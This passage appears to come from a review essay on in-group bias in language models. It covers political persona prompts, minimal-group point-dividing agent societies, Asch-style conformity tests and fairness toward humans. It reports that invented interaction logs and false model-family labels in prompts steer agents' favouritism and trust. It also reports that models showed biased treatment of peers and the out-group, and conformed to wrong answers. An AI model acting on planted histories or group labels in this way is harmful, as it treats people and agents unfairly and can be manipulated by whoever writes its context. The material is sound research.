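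Tuned models generally showed less of both biases, and in several the effect was not significant. Some of this difference may come from the longer prompt. Among the few models that could handle both prompts, switching to the longer one lowered both biases in one model but raised both in another.

The models in this study are now old, ranging from GPT-2, released in 2019, to models from early 2024. In *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns and Social Groups*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in Mandarin on ten Chinese models and found the same pattern in all of them. In newer tuned models such as DeepSeek-V3, both odds ratios were around 1.4. Written Chinese has a separate "they" for groups of women, and the base models produced negative sentences about this "they" somewhat more often than about the male one.

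### What the training text contributes

Hu and colleagues also tested whether changing the training text would change the bias. They further trained three families of models on Twitter posts by US Republicans and Democrats. After a single pass through the posts, the odds ratio for solidarity rose from 1.86 to 4.61, and for hostility from 1.83 to 6.50. A small GPT-2 trained on the Republican posts completed "They are" with "the evil Democrats who have failed America". Trained instead on the Democratic posts, the same model produced "just as despicable as Trump supporters".

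They then retrained the small GPT-2 on filtered versions of the posts. Removing half of the positive "we" sentences or half of the negative "they" sentences made little difference. Removing all sentences of both kinds lowered the biases to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below, and almost eliminated solidarity. *Large language models act as if they are part of a group* (Savcisens, 2025), a commentary on the paper, also traces the bias to the training data.

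But a sentence's tone is a crude measure of its attitude to a group. One of the negative "We are" sentences in the study is a company's apology to a customer, which doesn't disparage the company. A sentence calling a group vulnerable may count as negative even if it expresses sympathy. Much of the text on the web that uses "we" probably comes from companies and charities describing themselves to the public, and they would sound positive whether or not they had a rival.

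The pattern also appears in ordinary use. In a large collection of ChatGPT conversations, Hu and colleagues found odds ratios of 1.71 for solidarity and 1.40 for hostility in the chatbot's sentences. The users' sentences showed more of both, so the chatbot may have partly echoed them. Echoing doesn't explain everything, however, because in Chinese conversations Liu and colleagues found strong solidarity in the chatbot's sentences but no significant solidarity in the users'. Some of the chatbot's sentences may come from letters and adverts that users asked it to draft, where "we" means the user's company.

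### One set of weights, two parties

Unlike "We are", a persona prompt names the group or at least describes what its members value. *I Am Not Them* (Dong, Zhunis and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this kind, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama 2 an individualist persona in three Western languages and a collectivist one in three East Asian languages. The models rated 17 survey statements with and without the persona. Agreement with the persona's own values rose, but agreement with the opposite values fell about three times as much on average.

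Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *Persona Setting Pitfall*, moved to American politics and mainly tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The model rated six statements typical of Republicans and six typical of Democrats on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). It rated each statement 100 times, always in a new session. These were the averages:

| Identity in the prompt | Republican statements | Democratic statements |
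|---|---|---|
| None | −1.53 | 2.43 |
| Republican | 0.90 | −0.54 |
| Democrat | −2.54 | 2.84 |

The weights were the same in all three rows, but one sentence in the prompt turned moderate opposition to Republican statements into mild support, and strong support for Democratic statements into mild opposition.

But that sentence assigned beliefs as well as a group. It began "You are a Republican and believe that the government should provide fewer services", so the model was instructed to hold some of the opinions that the survey then measured. When Dong and colleagues used only the label or only the belief, the pattern remained but was much weaker.

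The persona also affected answers on subjects the prompt did not mention. Without an assigned identity, GPT-4o rejected hostile statements about women more firmly than hostile statements about men, by 1.52 points. The Republican prompt reduced this gap to 0.93. This resembles the effect of a prototype in self-categorization theory, in which people who identify with a group adopt the attitudes they see as typical of it.

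A simple rule of favouring one's own group does not fit all the results. When the prompt was "Suppose you are a woman", GPT-4o became less opposed to hostile statements about men, as the theory would predict, but it also became slightly less opposed to hostile statements about women, with its average moving from −2.58 to −2.43.

Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, combined personas with the "We are" test in five newer models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-3.1. They told each model to consider itself a conservative or a liberal, or gave it no persona, and had GPT-4.1 score the sentences for bias from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1's own sentences scored 45.2 for out-group hostility without a persona, 68.6 as a liberal and 87.2 as a conservative. Conservative personas scored higher than liberal ones on hostility in all five models, while liberal personas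 generally scored at least as high on solidarity.

GPT-4.1 is a questionable judge here because it scored its own sentences along with the others. Its scores differed from human scores by 12.6 points on average. Averaging over many sentences reduces random errors, but it would not correct any tendency to rate conservative wording as more hostile.

Prama and colleagues also looked at the words that appeared in similar contexts to "they". For the conservative persona, these included "hypocritical" and "intolerant". Without a persona, the words included "lovely", "gorgeous" and "multicolored", which sound more like descriptions of flowers or birds than of a rival group. This "they" is not an out-group in Tajfel and Turner's sense, because nobody is comparing it with an in-group.

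### Whom a persona believes

A model can agree with a political statement without giving up a correct answer. *Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a persona would lead a model to abandon an answer that was correct. The researchers took personas from a public collection of invented Americans and generated variants of each, from nearly identical to completely unrelated. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen3-8B answered a multiple-choice question alone, then saw the answers of two peers, one with a similar persona and one with a dissimilar persona, and answered again.

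In their main test, Lei and colleagues counted only questions the model had first answered correctly, and both peers gave wrong answers. They measured how much more often the model switched to the similar peer's error than to the dissimilar peer's. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult academic questions, the difference for GPT-4o was 4.3 percentage points when the peers' personas were about equally close to its own and 20.8 points when they were furthest apart. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from zero to 35.5 points.

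Because of this preference, the model also gained more from a correct peer when that peer's persona was similar to its own. With the personas furthest apart, GPT-4o reached 87.0 per cent accuracy when the similar peer was right but only 58.0 per cent when the dissimilar peer was. When Lei and colleagues hid the peers' personas, the preference fell to nearly zero. An instruction to judge answers on their merits also reduced it substantially.

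In a test with only one peer, GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer 38.3 per cent of the time from a similar peer and 30.8 per cent of the time from a dissimilar one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 75.5 and 72.6 per cent. Most of the peer's influence therefore came from the fact that it gave an answer, and similarity added a few points.

The similar peers may also have seemed more competent. In the paper's sample prompt, the model is a software engineer who values logic, the similar peer is a data scientist, and the dissimilar peer is an artist who prefers intuition to technical analysis. Anyone, including another artist, could reasonably trust the data scientist more on a physics question. Using many personas would correct for this only if the dissimilar peers seemed as competent on average as the similar ones. A better test would give both peers the same job and education and vary only their hometown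 or hobbies.

Even then, the result might not concern groups. The prompts describe individuals without grouping them. Deschrijver and Ramsey found that people favour someone who merely matches them in a coin toss, and the preference for similar personas could be the same kind of effect. This preference grows as the dissimilar peer becomes more different, as both comparative fit and a simple preference for similarity would predict.

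### Whether anyone stands behind the "we"

When a base model continues "We are" with "a group of talented young people", the "we" refers to the people who might have written such a sentence, not to the model. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds apply this point to chatbots, which they describe as playing characters. In their example, a game of twenty questions, a human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, whereas a model only has to give answers consistent with one another. If the user regenerates the final answer several times, the model may name a different object each time, because it never settled on one.

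On this view, a Republican persona is a role that GPT-4o can play, and opposition to Democratic values is part of that role. Prama and colleagues are similarly cautious about their results. They define bias in a model as text that would plausibly show bias if a person had written it, and they leave open whether the model has anything else that accompanies bias in people.

A defender of self-categorization theory could reply that the human "we" depends on context too. The same woman can see herself as a psychologist at work and a Welsh supporter at a rugby match, and each identity is real while it lasts. If her identities count even though they depend on context, it seems unfair to dismiss a model's "we" just because a prompt produced it.

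The reply is right that an identity can depend on context without being fake. But a person's context selects among identities she already has, and her past limits which ones fit. If someone told a lifelong trade unionist that she was a Republican who believed in the free market, she might play along for an afternoon, but she would still have her friends, her voting record and her reasons for joining the union. The label would fit her badly and, in the theory's terms, would not be very accessible. Tajfel's schoolboys accepted the label "Klee" easily because nothing in their lives contradicted it.

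### How firmly training holds

The comparable case for a model is a label that conflicts with a leaning it acquired in training. The Republican identity is such a label for GPT-4o, which leans towards the Democrats when given no identity. A single sentence assigning the Republican identity overcame this leaning, but only partly. As a Republican, GPT-4o agreed with Republican statements at 0.90, while as a Democrat it agreed with Democratic statements at 2.84, out of a maximum of 3. When Dong and colleagues assigned both identities at once, it still favoured Democratic statements, whichever identity came first. It also kept its original leaning when assigned the identity of a political independent or simply of a human.

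The default persona of a tuned model resists in another way. When Liu and colleagues gave the Chinese model Qwen-Plus only the words "We are", it replied that the user seemed to have left something out and offered to help. It treated the words as someone else's unfinished message, and it mentioned no group until the researchers asked it to write a sentence.

These limits persist from one session to the next because they are in the weights, but they are much weaker than the trade unionist's. A prompt can override much of their effect, and more training can change them. When Prama and colleagues trained a Llama model to prefer neutral judgements, the in-group score of its conservative persona fell from 93.4 to 24.5. People change their politics too, but they usually remember having been on the other side and may have to explain the change to old friends.

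The "We are" experiments show that models have learned to associate "we" with praise and "they" with criticism, and that the strength of this association depends on their training text. The persona experiments also show that giving a model a party's name or beliefs can elicit a wider set of opinions, including opinions about the party's rivals. The groups in these prompts are groups of people, not AI systems, and neither result requires the model itself to belong to a group. For example, two instances of GPT-4o can use "we" at the same time, one writing as a Republican and the other as a Democrat.

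## Models dividing points between arbitrary groups

A model's training text contains a great deal about Republicans, so the model associates many opinions with the word "Republican" but almost none with a label such as "Blue team". If a model favours the Blue team after a prompt has assigned it to that team, it is responding either to the shared label itself or to something it has learned about groups in general. Researchers have therefore adapted Tajfel's minimal group experiment, replacing the schoolboys he studied with language model agents. An agent is a model that software runs step by step. At each step, the software describes a situation, the model outputs an action, and the software carries it out.

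Messi Lee, an independent researcher, concluded in two 2026 preprints that models reproduce the human bias. In the September preprint, *Toward a social psychology of AI*, agents in arbitrary groups divided points once and favoured their own group. In the May preprint, *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, agents interacted for hundreds of turns.

### Kappas and Tilons

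For the May study, Lee ran societies of 20 agents, ten with the invented label Kappa and ten with the invented label Tilon. On each of 500 turns, the software chose one agent, paired it with another at random and offered it six actions: compliment its partner, cooperate, offer an alliance, acknowledge the partner neutrally, criticise the partner or gossip about someone else. The software also scored each agent's trust in every other agent from 0 to 1. All scores started at 0.5 and changed according to fixed rules. For example, a compliment raised the two agents' trust in each other by 0.15, and a neutral acknowledgement changed nothing.

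Lee tested six small models, with 7 to 12 billion weights each, and measured bias as average trust in the agent's own group minus average trust in the other group. This difference stayed within 0.008 of zero in all six models when the prompt did not show the partner's group. When the prompt showed it, the difference ranged from 0.014 for OLMo to 0.100 for Qwen3.

In one pair of consecutive turns, a Qwen3 agent from the Kappa group met two agents it trusted equally, at 0.50. It greeted the first, a Tilon, neutrally, but complimented the second, a Kappa, on its willingness to talk constructively. The models did not criticise or gossip more when they could see the group labels, so the bias mostly meant less kindness towards the out-group. Tajfel and Turner likewise separated favouritism from hostility. Lee warns that an auditor who only counted compliments and criticisms would miss the bias,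 because it lay in who received them.

Lee takes the contrast between hidden and visible labels as support for self-categorization theory, in which a category affects behaviour only when it is salient. But an agent that cannot tell which group its partner belongs to cannot discriminate, whatever its psychology. A ten-line program that gives more points to partners who share its label would show the same contrast. A better test of salience would keep both labels visible and vary how well they fitted the situation.

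Lee also tested Sherif's idea that scarcity worsens group conflict by limiting agents to two acts of cooperation or alliance in every ten of their own turns. Bias did not rise significantly in any model, and in Qwen3 it fell from 0.100 to 0.062. However, compliments remained unlimited, so agents could still favour their group without using up these acts.

The models may have shown bias because they took the labels as a hint about what to do, and Lee's test of this explanation doesn't rule it out. Lee compared the main study with earlier runs in which the prompt described the groups as competitors and told agents that cohesion could bring an advantage. If hints explained the bias, it should have been larger in those runs, but it was smaller in four of the six models. Llama's was 0.004, compared with 0.033 in the main study. However, Llama, Mistral and Gemma gave compliments in 98 to 99 per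 cent of turns under the competitive prompt, which left them little room to discriminate.

Lee also had each agent write a one-sentence private reason for its action. With labels visible, between 7 and 31 per cent of these reasons named a group, and Lee concludes that the models deliberately used the categories. The output format weakens this conclusion. The agent had to write its action before its reason, and a model produces text in order, so the written reason could not have influenced the action. The reasons are still evidence of what models associate with groups. One Qwen3 agent justified a neutral greeting by saying that the two of them came from "rival groups", although the prompt had not mentioned rivalry. The model may have learned from its training text to expect competition between groups, as Tajfel at first supposed the boys in his experiments had learned it from their society.

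The prompt for every turn also included the agent's current trust scores and a summary of its past interactions. So an agent that complimented a fellow Kappa late in the simulation might have been responding to the group label, a high trust score or a note about a pleasant exchange.

### The same choice with and without a log

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Yujiao Chen (2026) separated the effect of the label from the effect of the history by testing fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models in about 4,400 small societies.

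The standard society has eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. The software then adds a line to the logs of the agents involved. A Gold agent's log might record that A7, a Blue agent, gave it 4 points and gave the other 6 to A2, also Blue. By the end, each log has about thirty lines.

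Each agent then makes a series of decisions about two candidates. Every decision is a separate call to the model, which has no access to the agent's other decisions. The agent can use its past only if Chen includes the log in the prompt.

Favouritism is the number of points the agent gives the in-group candidate minus the number it gives the out-group candidate. A split of 7 to 3 scores 4, and an even split scores 0. Chen compares favouritism in three conditions and calculates two differences from them:

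- label effect = favouritism with labels only − favouritism with neither labels nor log
- history effect = favouritism with labels and log − favouritism with labels only

Chen calls the first of these the cue effect. In one version of the task, the agents had to give away all ten points. In the other, they could keep as many as they liked. Chen found no earlier minimal group study of models in which giving left the agent with less. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026), for example, agents divided resources between two other recipients.

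These are the averages for GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model:

| | Giving is free | Giving costs points |
|---|---|---|
| Label effect | 6.23 | 1.84 |
| History effect | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| Both together | 6.65 | 5.61 |

When giving points took nothing from the agent, the label alone moved the average split from about even to roughly 8 points against 2. Ten rounds of history added 0.42, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that included zero. When the agent could keep points, the label effect fell by more than two thirds and the history effect became the larger one, but total favouritism fell by only about one point. The bottom row gives this total, which by definition is the sum of the two effects, because favouritism with labels only cancels out when they are added.

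When the agent could not keep any points, some of the label effect came from the instructions. More than half of the replies in this version gave all ten points to one candidate. This share fell to 25 per cent when Chen deleted a sentence telling the agent that it would receive nothing either way, even though the agent still could not keep points. Once it could, no reply gave everything to one candidate. Chen suggests that having nothing to gain or lose encourages the model to act out its group membership.

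The version in which the model cannot give itself points is still closer to Tajfel's experiment, because his boys could not pay themselves either. GPT-4.1-mini's 6.23 out of ten is proportionally larger than the boys' three to five points out of 13, though the two tasks are too different for a close comparison. Turner had participants divide rewards between themselves and someone else, and found that people also favour a minimal group when this leaves less for themselves.

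Most of the other models followed the same pattern. Twelve OpenAI models had a label effect above 3 in the free version, and in all twelve the effect fell by about 2 to 7 points when giving became costly. In the costly version, the history effect was reliably positive in 13 of the 15 OpenAI models and reached about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved like the mid-sized OpenAI models, with a label effect of 2.73 and a history effect of 4.45.

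However, GPT-4.1-mini's figures depend on how the task is worded. When Chen put the same task in plain prose, the model's history effect fell from 3.77 to −0.10, and GPT-4o's from 2.45 to 0.58. Only the nine stronger models kept a history effect above 2 in all four wordings that Chen tried, so the general claim about history rests on them.

The figures are also averages over few societies, eight per model in these tests and four to eight across the preprint. The agents in a society share a history, so they cannot count as independent cases. However, the large effects appeared again when Chen repeated the tests on some of the models with new random seeds and lower sampling temperatures, which make word choice less random.

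### More generous, or more partisan?

Another weakness of the history effect as a measure is that agents became much more generous after reading a log. They kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points without a log. After reading one, all but two of the OpenAI models kept less than 3.

Suppose an agent without a log keeps 7 points, gives 2 to its own group's candidate and gives 1 to the other, so its favouritism is 1. With a log, it keeps 1 point and gives 6 and 3, so its favouritism is 3. The history effect is 2 points, but the agent is giving away more without becoming more partisan, because its own group's candidate gets twice as much as the other in both cases.

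Such a change could explain part of the largest effects. For instance, GPT-5.6 Terra had a label effect of 2.25 and a history effect of 7.75 in the costly version. These add up to 10, the score of an agent that gives all its points to its in-group candidate. An agent that keeps seven points cannot score above 3, however strongly it favours its group, so Terra may have been almost as biased before it read the log. Keeping points also exaggerates the drop in the label effect when giving becomes costly, because an agent that keeps four points has only six left to divide between the candidates.

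Chen recognises that the log carries a "generosity norm" but still uses the difference in points as the main measure. The in-group's share of the points given would separate a change in generosity from a change in favouritism. However, more generosity could not turn in-group favouritism into out-group favouritism, and Chen produced that reversal in another experiment by changing what the log contained.

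### New names for old partners

Chen first had to find out what the agents were recognising, because an agent whose log listed A3 on the Blue team could identify A3's group even when the decision showed no labels. Favouritism without visible labels might therefore reflect either a lasting attitude to the group or just the use of information in the log.

Chen showed the agent the same two candidates under new names and left the old names in the log. With no labels visible, favouritism disappeared in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models and fell from 6.58 to 0.11 in Claude Haiku 4.5. This was almost inevitable, because the agent could no longer tell which candidate was which. Still, the result shows that the bias had seemed to persist because the agent recognised individuals.

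Chen presents this as a correction of earlier work, including Lee's May study, but Lee never reported a bias that persisted when the labels were hidden. In Lee's simulation, the bias disappeared without the labels, and the audit did not detect the pattern of who received which action.

When labels were visible, renaming the candidates made almost no difference in 11 of the 15 models and shifted the others by at most 1.4 points. The agents needed only a candidate's group, not its identity. They also favoured strangers who carried their label. Chen added a line to the log introducing two newcomers, with their groups and a note that neither had interacted with anyone yet. GPT-4.1-mini's history effect was 3.49 towards these newcomers, compared with 3.77 towards familiar partners.

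The log therefore affected how the agent treated individuals even when their group was the only other information it had about them. People do the same when they treat a stranger as a typical member of a group, which self-categorization theory was designed to explain.

### Histories that never happened

Chen then replaced the real logs with invented ones. In one, each group had favoured itself. In another, everybody had split their points evenly. In a third, the agent's group had favoured the other group. To set the group's record against an individual's, Chen made a fourth log in which both groups had favoured themselves, but the in-group candidate had been mean to the agent and the out-group candidate had been generous. Of the last two logs, one contained only the agent's own choices from the self-favouring history, and the other contained only everyone else's.

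Giving was costly in all these tests. The decision showed no labels, so the agent had to take the candidates' groups from the log. The table gives average favouritism for GPT-4.1-mini and for three models that had split their points evenly when they played the ten rounds themselves:

| What the log showed | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group favoured itself | 5.97 | 5.61 | 5.74 | 0.83 |
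| Everyone split evenly | 1.15 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| The agent's group favoured the other | −5.04 | −6.72 | −5.91 | −3.23 |
| Mean insider, generous outsider | 4.31 | −7.51 | −4.80 | −4.02 |
| Only the agent's own choices | 5.07 | 0.23 | 1.61 | −0.28 |
| Only other agents' choices | 4.21 | 4.96 | 3.63 | 0.65 |

After an even-handed history, favouritism was between 0 and 1.6 in every model. When the agent's own group had favoured the other group, favouritism was negative in all 18 models. GPT-5.6 Terra gave the out-group candidate 9 points more than the in-group candidate.

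Some of the models that had split evenly in live play still responded to groups. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, divided its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. Chen explains this as a self-sustaining habit: Astra opened every game with an even split, so its log contained even splits, and it kept making them. When given an invented log of groups favouring themselves, Astra showed 5.61 points of favouritism. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also split evenly from the first round in live play, but it followed the invented histories in both directions.

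Claude Opus 5.5 was different in that it favoured the other group by 3.23 points when the log showed its own group doing so, but favoured its own group by only 0.83 points when the log showed in-group favouritism. Chen infers that it has a built-in reluctance to favour its own side. If so, the model has a lasting disposition, probably from training, that works against in-group bias, and what an agent has observed does not fully explain what it does.

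### Following the group or repaying a favour

Chen concludes that the agents are conforming to behaviour they have observed in their group rather than acquiring an identity. They use the group label to extend this behaviour to strangers, though the stronger models stop doing so when an individual's own record suggests otherwise.

The reversed history is good evidence against a fixed preference for one's own group. It counts equally against the motive in the 1979 theory, because an agent that wanted its group to come out ahead should have resisted giving more to the other side, at least a little. The reversal also helps address a concern about all experiments of this kind. Barrie and Törnberg warned in 2025 that the behaviour of a society of models may be indistinguishable from recall of its training data, and Chen replies that a model reciting the minimal group experiment would not favour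 the out-group.

But conformity is only one explanation of the reversal. As Chen describes them, the logs record only the allocations that an agent made or received, so they leave out dealings between other agents. All of the agent's information about its group's behaviour comes from allocations in which it stood to gain or lose.

An agent that gives more to those who have given more to it would favour its own group after a history in which each group favoured itself, because its fellow members had been generous to it. If its group had favoured the other side, its fellow members would have given it less, and the same rule would lead it to favour the other group. The rule would produce both patterns without any regard for norms.

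GPT-6 Astra, which Chen calls "a pure conformist", fits this rule in every row of the table. It favoured its own group when that group's members had been generous and the other group when they had not. When choosing between an ungenerous insider and a generous outsider, it favoured the outsider by 7.51 points, although both groups had favoured themselves. When the log contained only its own choices, it had nobody to repay, and its favouritism was 0.23. Conformity can explain the fourth row only with the added assumption that an individual's record overrides the norm.

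Repayment cannot explain most of the other models' results. GPT-4.1-mini favoured its group by 5.07 points after reading only about its own past choices, which gave it no favours to return. It seems to have continued the pattern it found under its own name, which is not the same as conforming to a group. We would expect this from a system trained to predict text, and people also like to be consistent with their past choices.

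Repayment also does not easily explain the favouritism towards labelled strangers, since a newcomer has given the agent nothing. The favouritism is closer to Yamagishi's generalised reciprocity, but that requires the agent to expect something back from the group, and Chen did not measure what the agents expected. To separate repayment from conformity, an experiment could give the agent a log in which it watched others divide points among themselves but never received any.

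### What would count as identity

Even if conformity is the right explanation, it would not rule out social identity, because self-categorization theory also predicts that members conform to their group's norms, whether the norm is fairness or generosity to outsiders. The even and reversed histories therefore count against an inbuilt wish to win, but they are compatible with self-categorization theory.

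The two explanations differ over whose behaviour an agent copies. An agent that merely imitates should follow whatever pattern dominates its log, whereas one that has categorised itself as Blue should follow the Blues and give less weight to what the Golds do. Chen's invented histories do not test this, because the log of other agents' choices includes both groups, and in the self-favouring history both groups behave the same way.

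An experimenter could test whether group membership determines which norm an agent follows by using a single log in which the Blues split points evenly and the Golds give more to their own group. One agent would read the log as a Blue, another as a Gold and a third with no group. If the Blue agent split points evenly and the Gold agent favoured the Golds, membership would be determining the norm. If all three behaved alike, imitation would be enough to explain their behaviour.

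The test that pairs a mean insider with a generous outsider comes closest to separating the explanations, because it sets an individual's record against their group membership. Under depersonalisation, that record should count for less, because group members seem interchangeable. With labels hidden, the 11 stronger OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider, while the four smallest favoured the mean insider. When Chen displayed the labels, the mid-sized models moved back towards their group. GPT-4.1's in-group favouritism rose from −1.62 to about 0.5, and GPT-4o's from −1.27 to about 1.4.

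Self-categorization theory would predict this shift when a group becomes more salient, and the shift is the best evidence in the preprint for a process like the human one. However, it is only two or three points in mid-sized models. A displayed label also makes the candidates' groups easier to identify, so the models may simply have given more weight to the most accessible information.

Conformity to observed behaviour doesn't explain the label effect either. An agent without a log has observed nobody, yet when giving was costly, GPT-4.1-mini still favoured its own group by 1.84 points and GPT-5.4 by 4.36. The bias must come from the weights or the wording of the prompt. It could be a learned rule that groups favour their own members, or a preference for anything that matches, like the one Deschrijver and Ramsey found in people after a coin toss.

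Chen's experiments therefore make it unlikely that a label gives a model a stake in its group's success, which is one strong version of the identity claim. They do not rule out that the models categorise themselves. The models must use the categories somehow to treat labelled strangers as they do, but the scores are not enough to determine whether "my group" means more to a model than "the group whose name appears next to mine".

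All of these results come from one preprint by one author, and 15 of its 18 models come from one developer. The size of the societies also matters. GPT-4.1-mini's history effect was 5.95 with two agents on each side, but 3.49 with nine on each side. In societies of three against nine, the minority showed the stronger effect, 5.8 points against 4.3, which agrees with Lee's September preprint. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that interaction between models can amplify their biases or overturn them, and that these effects change nonlinearly with the number of agents, so a result from eight agents may not hold for eight hundred.

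The preprint also contains experiments on persecution, leaving the group, pride and changing groups, in which Chen asked the agents directly how strongly they identified with their group.

### A log in place of a memory

A model that keeps no memory between calls can still act on a shared past if the prompt includes a record of it. In Chen's experiments, the log provided that record. The history effect grew as the log became longer, but at different speeds for different models. It levelled off after two rounds for GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, at 6.6 and 7.4 respectively, but was still changing after ten rounds for GPT-4.1.

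Chen also ran conditions without history, in which the agents had played the same ten rounds but their prompt did not include the log. Their partners' earlier behavior then had no influence on the decision. This loss is more thorough than amnesia. The patients with Korsakoff's syndrome still tended to prefer a man after forgetting the good things they had heard about him, but the ten rounds did not alter the model's weights, so no such preference could remain without the log.

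A false log had as much effect on the agents as a true one. They had no other record to check it against, and they treated ten invented rounds, some of them about themselves, as their past. When GPT-4.1-mini read only a list of its own supposed choices, it continued the favouritism in the list, though it had made none of those choices. People can also acquire false memories, but a person who reads a false account of how she treated her colleagues can usually check it against her memory and her colleagues' behaviour.

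A supplied record can also set a model's trust in an individual. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a history of someone's earlier statements and asked how likely that person's judgement was to be sound. They asked again after the person had strongly agreed or disagreed with the model's stated opinion. In 86 per cent of 712 such measurements, trust moved in the direction their mathematical model predicted. The language model had no earlier contact with the person, so its starting level of trust depended on the history in the prompt.

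Group membership can be faked in the same way. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) mixed agents built on different model families and gave some of them false family labels. The effect on cooperation followed the label in the prompt, regardless of the agent's actual model family. Changing a few words of text can therefore change both what such an agent treats as its group's past actions and who it treats as a member.

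## Which others a model treats as its own kind

An agent belongs to the Blue team only because a prompt puts it there, whereas a label such as "AI" or "Qwen model" may be true regardless of the prompt. Self-categorization theory suggests that true labels should have more influence. Most assistants learn in training to describe themselves as AI, which should make that category more accessible than "Blue", and the distinction between AI and human matches real differences in many situations.

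*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) compared true labels with arbitrary ones in the same task and found that the arbitrary labels produced a larger gap in the models' trust.

### Seven peers with the wrong answer

Their experiment adapts Solomon Asch's studies of conformity from the 1950s. Asch asked people which of three lines matched another line in length, after several accomplices had all named the wrong one. Participants went along with the accomplices on about 32 per cent of these trials.

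Soffer and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, each with 3 to 72 billion weights. The nine tasks included a text version of Asch's line-comparison test, science questions and logic puzzles. A model first answered each question alone. If it was right, it got the question again in a new context, with answers from seven invented participants who had all chosen the same wrong option. Conformity is the share of these repeat trials in which the model switched to that option.

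When the prompt did not mention groups, conformity averaged 13.3 per cent. In the other conditions, the prompt told the model which group it was in, and a label beside each answer gave the participant's group:

| Model's group / other group | Conformity to own group | Conformity to other group |
|---|---|---|
| AI / human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family / GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Blue / Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |

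The rise with peers from the model's own family was not statistically significant, and neither was the small fall with human peers.

The gap between the two columns is 5.6 points for AI and human, 9.5 for model families and 12.2 for colours. Accessibility would predict the reverse order. Perhaps real categories carry other information that weakens the effect. A model may have learned that humans and GPT models are often right, whereas the label "Green" indicates only that the participant is in the other group.

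For comparison, Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment on people by Abrams and others. Conformity was 32 per cent without groups, 58 per cent when the majority came from the participant's own group and 8 per cent when it came from another group. These changes are far larger in percentage points than the models' changes, but the models started from a lower level. Relative to their starting levels, people conformed about 80 per cent more to their own group, and the models at most about 30 per cent more. When the majority came from another group, people's conformity fell to a quarter of its starting level, and the models' conformity to the Green group fell to about a third. The models therefore resembled people more in discounting outsiders than in following their own group. Dong, Zhunis and colleagues had found a similar imbalance with cultural personas.

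### Why AI peers persuade more than human ones

Soffer and colleagues suggest two reasons why the models did not discount human majorities. Training may teach models to defer to people. Or a model may treat unlabelled participants in a study as human, in which case the baseline already measured conformity to humans and the label "human participant" added no information.

Either way, AI peers were more persuasive than human ones. This need not be group loyalty, because a model could expect AI assistants to do better on exam questions than study volunteers. Another of the team's tests shows how much apparent reliability matters. Conformity rose to 19.6 per cent when the prompt described the peers as "safety-aligned" and gave the model no group of its own. It fell to 6.2 per cent when the peers were described as lacking this credential. The colour labels are better evidence of a group effect,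 since there is no reason to think Blues know more science than Greens.

The best evidence that the models were categorising their peers comes from trials in which one of the seven gave the correct answer. In Asch's experiments, a single accomplice who did this cut conformity to about 5.5 per cent. Among the models, a dissenter from the majority's own group made almost no difference, while one from the other group increased conformity. Averaged over the three kinds of label, conformity to an in-group majority rose from 16.7 per cent to 21.4 per cent when an outsider gave the right answer. If six Blues answer C and a Green correctly answers B, a Blue model is more likely to choose C than if all seven were Blues answering C.

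Comparative fit can explain this. When the only dissenter is Green, the answers divide along group lines, so group membership accounts for the disagreement. Comparative fit can also explain the opposite case, where a correct answer from an in-group member lowered conformity to an out-group majority from 7.6 to 5.2 per cent. However, dissent within a group should also make the group boundary less clear and reduce the majority's influence, and this didn't happen in these models.

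Most of the group effects disappeared when the model had to explain its reasoning before answering. Conformity without labels fell to 6.7 per cent, and the rates with in-group majorities (8.1 per cent) and out-group majorities (5.6 per cent) did not differ significantly from that. The colours still had a small effect, and a correct insider still reduced conformity to an out-group majority. The model seems to use the group label mainly as a shortcut, and to rely on it less once it has worked through the problem.

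The 12 models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may respond differently. The effect could also change over a longer exchange, since each model received its peers' answers only once.

### Fairness towards humans

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* tested how fairly agents share rather than whose answers they trust, using an allocation task closer to Tajfel's. The researchers put 64 agents in two groups and had them divide points using payoff matrices with 13 columns. The three kinds of matrix differed in how much the out-group lost for each point the in-group gained.

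When both groups consisted of agents, the agents favoured their own. In all three kinds of matrix, their choices moved significantly towards the in-group recipient, compared with choices between two members of the same group. When the researchers described the other group as entirely human, the bias vanished and the agents chose columns near the middle. The absence of bias depends on the agent believing that the other party is human, so the bias can return when the agent is unsure.

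The agents in the all-AI condition discriminated against other AIs, so all being AIs did not unite them. Self-categorization theory can accommodate this, because a category that includes everyone present does not distinguish anyone. But the theory also predicts that the category will become salient when the other group is human. The teams are then divided into AI and human, so favouritism should have grown.

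The researchers' explanation is that models absorb a general bias from human text but also learn a norm about people that limits the bias when a human is involved. The norm might require fairness to every person, or it might only exempt humans from being treated as an out-group. An experiment could distinguish these by having an agent divide points between two humans, one assigned to its own team and one to the other. A fairness norm should produce an even split, while an agent that only exempts humans from out-group treatment might still favour the human on its team.

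A norm of this kind would also explain why humans did better in the allocation task than in the conformity task. Training an assistant to treat people fairly would encourage it to give them equal points, but not to accept their answer to a physics question.

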